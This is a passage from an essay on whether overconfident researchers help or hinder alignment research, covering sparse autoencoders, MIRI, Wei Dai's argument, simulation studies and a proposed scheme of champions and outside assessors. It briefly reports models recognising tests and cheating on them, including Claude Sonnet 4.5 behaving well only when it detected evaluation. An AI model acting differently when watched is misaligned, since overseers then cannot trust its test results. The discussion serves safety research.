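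Reinforcement learning from human feedback works well on present models, but that does not show that it helps to align dangerous ones, which is the question that matters most. The linear probe is a smaller example. This old, simple tool outperformed a technique that had received far more of the field's effort. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how good it was, but they had included it as a baseline, and its survival did not depend on overconfident supporters.

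The field's lack of a clear case is unsurprising, because nobody can run a trial like Marshall's on an agenda for very powerful systems until such a system exists. There is some evidence that alignment researchers abandon agendas, but very little that the agendas they abandon are mistaken, or that stubborn colleagues later revive good agendas that others gave up.

### How much two cases can tell us

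The lags of 17 and 25 months run from a confident statement to a change of plan, which doesn't mean that the agenda was wrong. They are therefore less encouraging than they sound beside the theoretical wait of nine years. Smith and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in sparse autoencoders from a fixable one, and they mention a recent variant that had made substantial progress on two known problems. They would return to the subject if such work went well. MIRI's theory may have been sound too. Palmer's readers also changed their plans, and they were right only that his study was large.

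The cases are also a biased sample, because people can only measure the corrections that have happened. Suppose many overconfident agendas start at the same time, each with the same small chance of correction every month, so that correction takes nine years on average. A historian who looks back after three years will find that 28 percent have been corrected, after an average of 17 months. If she ignores the other 72 percent, she will think the field corrects itself quickly. Both research groups also chose to publish embarrassing conclusions, and less candid groups may have drifted away from their agendas without telling anyone, or kept pursuing them.

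Finally, researchers follow fashions, and one who leaves a project because it has become unpopular will look much like one who leaves because it has failed. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticises the DeepMind team's new approach, describes the attempt to fully understand neural networks as a slow bet that is hard to sell when people feel pressed for time. The team gave mixed reasons for changing its approach. It was disappointed by the progress so far, but it also wanted results within about ten years, and more capable models had given it more interesting things to study.

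A deadline can produce the same confusion. If people suddenly expect AGI in three years instead of twenty, they have good reason to drop every agenda that needs ten, including the ones that would have worked. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests, in what they call a provocative version of the claim, that nobody could have explained in advance how the most important breakthroughs would prove useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. This is the trap in premise 1, except that everyone abandons the agenda out of impatience rather than because of a run of bad results.

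One way to tell a correction from a change of fashion is to ask what result changed people's minds. Smith and colleagues could point to a failed prediction, while MIRI could point only to a general lack of progress. That is weaker evidence, though a researcher with a deadline may have nothing better to act on.

### Why the correction may come soon enough

On a hopeful reading of this history, developers only have to avoid relying on an unsound agenda, even if some people still believe in it. If developers demand 99 percent confidence before relying on an agenda, one or two bad results should stop them.

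The tests are also getting better. DeepMind's researchers say they learned far more from practical tasks than from their earlier measurements. Researchers can also now directly study faults they could once only speculate about, such as models recognising tests and cheating on them. An agenda that once went years without feedback may now fail or succeed within months.

Researchers have even caught a misleading test while they were using it. Google DeepMind describes how, when Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero. An overconfident company might have announced that its methods had solved the problem. Anthropic's interpretability researchers instead identified the model's internal signal that it was being tested and subtracted it, and misbehaviour reappeared in about 8 percent of cases.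 Their technique was crude, since they derived the signal from a single pair of contrasting prompts, but it worked well enough to show that the tests had been misleading.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests, despite commercial pressure. The two research groups changed course without an outsider forcing them to. If people can abandon years of work because of a few disappointing results, a developer that has not yet committed itself should find it easier to change course.

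### Why it may come too late

A pessimist can accept all of those facts and reply that they come from easier situations. Smith and colleagues could openly compare two methods on a task. Soares had no such task, and he and his colleagues took longer to lose hope, even though they were watching for signs of failure and had no product to protect. In neither case did a developer withdraw a system because an alignment agenda had proved unsound. The researchers lost time and some pride when they gave up their projects. A company would lose much more if it had built an agenda into its training process, promised a release date and told regulators that its system was safe.

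The timing is also uncomfortably close. If the next overrated agenda becomes popular today and takes 17 months to lose its appeal, as sparse autoencoders did for one team, the correction will come in March 2028, the month in which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If it takes 25 months, the correction will come in November 2028. Even then, only the first group of researchers will have changed their minds, and their colleagues, their funders and every developer would still have to follow.

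The executive will stop after one bad result on a strong test, but an unsound agenda that teaches models to pass tests may never produce one. If such an agenda passes 75 percent of the time, exactly as often as a sound one, no number of tests will lower her confidence on average, and the nine-year wait becomes endless. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem with Sonnet 4.5 partly because a score of zero looked too good to be true. If the model had misbehaved in 3 percent of the tests, they might have taken that for ordinary progress.

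## Whether persistence requires overconfidence

Overconfident researchers can take years to correct, so it matters whether a field needs them. Premise 2 is that overconfident people keep working on approaches that others would drop. That may be true, but people with accurate beliefs might do the same work. A volunteer in a search party will comb her own square of the map carefully even though she knows the missing walker is probably in someone else's, as long as an organiser has divided up the squares.

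### A hundred agents and a one-dollar task

In the LessWrong post *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, Wei Dai argues that false beliefs can be useful. Almost every scientific idea has turned out to be wrong or subtly flawed, he says, so when a new one appears, some people should develop it and others should look for its flaws. Someone who is overconfident in the idea will be keener to develop it, and someone who is too sceptical will look harder for flaws. Since everyone benefits from scientific knowledge, individuals have too little reason to put in the work of producing it themselves. These errors can make up for this by giving them extra motivation.

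In the comments on the post, Dai imagines 100 perfectly rational agents who are all 99 percent sure that an idea is true. If the idea has a flaw, one agent could find it at an expected cost of $1, and knowing about it would be worth $10 to each of them. He says none of them will look for a flaw, but that an agent who was irrationally only 80 percent sure would.

The arithmetic works if the agent pays the dollar to look whether or not there is a flaw. (If she paid only when there was one, everybody would want to look.) A rational agent expects to gain 1 percent of $10, or 10 cents, which is less than the cost. The sceptic expects 20 percent of $10, or $2, so she looks. The group's expected gain is $10 (1 percent of $1,000) for the dollar she spends. On average, the sceptic loses 90 cents by her error, and the other 99 agents gain $9.90 between them.

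Several commenters reply that the group could get the same benefit without the error. One suggests that each agent roll a die and do the task if it comes up one, and another suggests taking turns. The table compares these options.

| Who looks for the flaw | Chance that someone looks | Average gain to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $0 |
| One sceptic | 100% | $9.00 |
| Whoever's turn it is | 100% | $9.00 |
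| Anyone who rolls a one on a 100-sided die | 63% | $5.34 |
| Anyone who rolls a one on a 43-sided die | 90% | $6.72 |
| Eleven sceptics, unaware of each other | 100% | −$1.00 |

A group does as well when its members take turns being the sceptic as when one person always is. Rolling a die to decide who is sceptical gets three quarters of the benefit at best, using a die with about 43 sides. It is also hard to get the right number of people to err, because the group needs exactly one sceptic and would be worse off with eleven than with none.

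Dai answers that coordination can be expensive. He stipulates that his agents have no cheap way to collect taxes or enforce contracts. Using dice doesn't remove the problem because, as another reply points out, an agent accepts the risk of having to do the work only if the others accept it too. With the 43-sided die, anyone who secretly skips her roll saves more than two cents on average and gives up only a small fraction of a cent. One commenter finds the comparison unfair because Dai forbids the rational group to solve its problem but lets the other group solve it by making an error.

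Both sides are right on their own assumptions, so which one is right in practice depends on how much coordination costs. If each agent paid one cent, they could hire someone to look, which would be worthwhile as long as arranging it cost less than $9. Research fields already have funders who do this.

Dai also argues from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument less critically when you already believe its conclusion. If everyone is 99.9 percent sure of an idea, even a well-paid reviewer may miss its flaws, so easy coordination doesn't answer this argument. A commenter replies that people can learn to judge arguments separately from their conclusions. He doesn't believe in homeopathy, but he sees that many arguments against it misdescribe what homeopaths do. Some people evidently can do this, but the discussion contains no evidence about how many.

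### Separating belief from the choice of work

In most simulations that support the case for stubbornness, researchers always study whatever they believe in, so it is hard to tell whether the group benefits from their beliefs or from their work. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues varied beliefs and work separately in *The Mix Matters*.

In one version of Zollman's model, groups of 3 to 12 researchers share all their results and compare two methods with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500. In each round, they also tell each other their estimates. Steadfast researchers ignore their colleagues' estimates. Conciliatory researchers either adopt the group's average or keep their own estimate but hold it less firmly.

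Justin and colleagues combined these responses with three rules for choosing what to study:

- Always test the method that looks better.
- Do the same, but test the other one 0.5 percent of the time.
- Stay with the current method until the other has looked better for ten rounds.

Under the first rule, steadfast groups found the better method significantly more often than conciliatory groups. Conciliatory researchers soon agreed with one another, so they all tested the same method and could abandon the better one together. Under the second rule, steadfast and conciliatory groups did equally well.

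The third rule allows persistence without false belief, because a researcher can conclude that the other method is better and still carry on with her own for a while. Steadfast and conciliatory groups both did better under this rule than under the first, though steadfast groups kept an advantage. That advantage shrank when researchers had to wait longer. With a wait of 50 rounds, steadfast ten-member groups found the better method in 95.7 percent of runs, compared with 93.1 percent for conciliatory groups of the same size.

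These results suggest that a group can get most of the benefit by changing what people work on without changing their beliefs, but they don't test overconfidence directly. Steadfast researchers in this model accept every result and ignore only others' opinions. They lose little by doing so because they have already seen the data behind those opinions.

Justin and colleagues note that someone could read their steadfast groups as irrational individuals forming a rational group. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about explaining real groups this way. They argue that information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence, are more usefully seen as a matter of cooperation. A scientist who works on an unlikely idea may similarly be cooperating with colleagues who are working on the likelier ones.

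Occasional exploration works in the simulation partly because there are many rounds. Ten researchers who each try the other method 0.5 percent of the time will run about 500 experiments on it in 10,000 rounds. If ten alignment teams each ran six informative tests a year, the same rule would give a neglected agenda one test every three years or so. A field with so few tests has to set aside a fixed share of its work for neglected agendas, and a tenth of the tests would give such an agenda six a year.

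### Other ways to keep a field varied

Wu and O'Connor compare ways a scientific community might keep its approaches diverse. They point out that if a community agrees to divide up the work, its members don't have to disagree about which theory is best. The table gives their view of the main options, except in the last column.

| Method | Wu and O'Connor's view | Does anyone need an unjustified belief? |
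|---|---|---|
| Funders reserve some money for less promising work | Promising | No |
| A lottery among reasonable proposals, weighted towards the favourites | Useful when experts disagree and accuracy matters more than speed | No |
| Recruiting people from more varied backgrounds and promoting neglected researchers' work | Promising, with little risk | No |
| Limiting communication | Usually too costly, but helpful for some independent checks | No |
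| Encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias | Risky, because the field may split permanently | Often |

They cite the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole, as a case where limited communication helped. Four teams processed the data separately before comparing their pictures, so a mistake by one team could not spread to the others.

Wu and O'Connor also describe problems where a researcher can correctly believe her approach is inferior and still be right to continue. A drug may be worse than its rival when patients take it alone, but much better in combination with a treatment nobody has tried yet. If everyone abandons the drug, nobody will discover the combination.

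Funders who want to coordinate research face some obstacles. Scientists mostly choose their own topics, and moving a laboratory to a new one can require expensive equipment or retraining. People who take on unlikely ideas are also less likely to get credit for a discovery, so Wu and O'Connor think it may be fair to compensate them. In the United States, businesses fund 72 percent of research and development, which leaves much of it outside public funders' control. Alignment research has the same problem, since companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do a lot of it. Coordination is therefore harder than some of Dai's critics assume, though not as hopeless as he stipulates.

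### What real belief adds

Funding an agenda doesn't make a researcher care about it, and the philosopher Wesley Buckwalter thinks that caring usually depends on belief. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* (2022), he defends the rule that researchers should believe the central claims they publish. He argues that research takes years of hard work, and that people are unlikely to keep it up unless they think they are right about something. He accepts that a doubt or a worry can start an inquiry, but thinks that belief usually sustains it.

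Buckwalter also argues that published claims are more likely to be true if their authors believe them, and that readers depend on authors' sincerity because they can't check everything. Other philosophers would exempt papers meant to start a debate, so that a researcher could argue for a view she doesn't hold. Buckwalter replies that people often start debates to advance their careers, so the rule that authors must believe what they publish may be needed most for these papers.

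Buckwalter's rule allows a researcher who expects her agenda to fail to publish almost anything about it if she qualifies it enough. She can't write that her method will align a superintelligence, but she can write that it has perhaps one chance in twenty of working and explain why that makes it worth studying. The rule therefore discourages overconfidence in print, because authors have to match their claims to their evidence.

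Buckwalter gives the example of the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in 1907 and 1908 that X-rays and gamma rays might be made of matter. In one article Bragg called this almost certain, but he wrote privately that the theory seemed to be the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Critics of the rule cite Bragg as a scientist who published more than he believed, while Buckwalter points out that he often hedged. On either reading, Bragg energetically pursued an idea that he was not privately certain of and that turned out to be wrong about X-rays.

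Buckwalter gives no figure for how much harder believers work, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose an agenda has a 5 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, a believer has a 60 percent chance of making it work and an equally able sceptic has a 40 percent chance. Overall, the believer succeeds 3 percent of the time and the sceptic 2 percent, so real belief adds one success per hundred attempts.

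Suppose, as before, that a company gains 1 by relying on a sound agenda and loses 99 by relying on an unsound one. The extra success is then worth 0.01 on average. If the agenda is unsound, the believer's enthusiasm cancels out that gain by raising the chance that a company relies on it by just one in 9,400. If success would prevent a catastrophe, and is therefore also worth 99, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. So a field benefits from a believer's energy only if her belief has very little influence on what companies do.

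Belief also helps with recruitment. Few people will join a project whose leader tells them it will probably fail, and a confident leader may attract the staff and money that a neglected agenda needs. But she can also attract too many people, as may have happened with sparse autoencoders. People who join because of an exaggerated forecast may also be leaving a better agenda.

### When the evidence may never come

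A believer and a sceptic working on the same bad agenda will stop at about the same time if feedback is good, because clear results will convince them both. With weak feedback, the believer can carry on far longer than the sceptic.

At six weak tests a year, the researcher who starts out 95 percent sure of an unsound agenda takes nearly nine years on average to lose confidence in it. Someone who took on the same agenda as a long shot can agree beforehand to stop after two years unless it passes at least seven of its twelve tests. She can stop without changing her mind, because she never expected the agenda to work.

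The deadline has a downside, and how large it is depends on how good the tests are. The table shows the results for the weak and strong tests from the earlier example.

| Kind of test | Unsound agendas stopped after two years | Sound agendas stopped after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84% | 33% |
| Strong | 99% | 5% |

With weak tests, the deadline ends a third of the sound agendas, which is the mistake described in premise 1. A believer who ignored the deadline might save one of them. But if only five agendas in a hundred are sound, the deadline frees the people working on 80 unsound ones and stops fewer than two sound ones. If the researchers on a stopped agenda keep good records, someone else can restart it when better tests appear.

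Weak feedback also changes what outsiders hear from experts. Suppose 20 people try an agenda, and their estimates of its chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Those below 80 percent gradually leave for other work. A company that later consults the remaining experts will find four, with an average estimate of about 90 percent. All four may be honest, but the company hears only from people confident enough to stay. If people had stayed because a funder assigned them to the agenda, their opinions would be a fairer sample.

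### A champion, written criteria and outside assessors

A field could try to keep a believer's energy while limiting the influence of her belief. One commenter on Dai's post wonders whether institutions could let a scientist's irrational scepticism affect her motivation but not her other decisions. Another replies that courts may be an example, because the people who argue each side don't decide the case. A third doubts that anyone who knows how courts work in practice would choose them as a model of rational groups.

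For an alignment agenda, the arrangement might work like this:

1. A funder pays a champion and a small team for two years, and guarantees the champion another year's salary whatever happens.
2. Before they start, she writes down twelve tests and what her agenda predicts for each. She agrees that the grant will end if the agenda passes fewer than seven.
3. Assessors check that each test could detect a failure, for example by trying it on a model with a planted fault.
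4. The team publishes every result, including the ones it doesn't like.
5. After two years, the assessors count the passes and decide whether the grant continues. Their own jobs, funding and reputations must not depend on the answer.

The champion can be as overconfident as she likes about the agenda while she works on it, but she should give the assessors a more careful estimate. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes between what a person's own model implies, what she concludes after allowing for the chance that it is wrong, and what she believes after also considering her peers' opinions. For one champion, the three figures might be 60, 30 and 10 percent. She can use the first to choose her next experiment, but report all three to the assessors.

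Passing weak tests would justify more work on a research agenda, but not relying on it. If the agenda began with a 5 percent chance of being sound, seven or more passes would typically raise that to about 18 percent. This may be enough for another grant, but a company that needs 99 percent confidence should not rely on the agenda yet.

The ulcer story shows how written criteria can backfire. Suppose a champion of the bacterial hypothesis had promised in 1950 to give up if a large study of biopsies found no bacteria. After Palmer's study, she would have kept her promise and wrongly abandoned the hypothesis. The check in step 3 might have prevented this, because assessors who tried Palmer's stain on tissue known to contain the bacteria could have seen how poorly it showed them. But that check requires a known example, and nobody can yet give alignment assessors an example of the dangerous system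 they are worried about.

Independent assessors may also be hard to find. In a small field, the people who understand an agenda well enough to judge it have often worked on it, worked on a rival agenda, or worked for a company that wants to use it. Opponents can sometimes agree on a fair test, and Buckwalter recommends adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study and publish the result together. He adds that such collaborations are rare, perhaps especially where people need them most.

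A determined champion can get around the deadline too. She may choose tests that her agenda is bound to pass, or find a new donor when the grant ends. The assessors can refuse easy tests, but they can't stop another donor from funding her or a company from adopting her method in the first year, before they reach a verdict.
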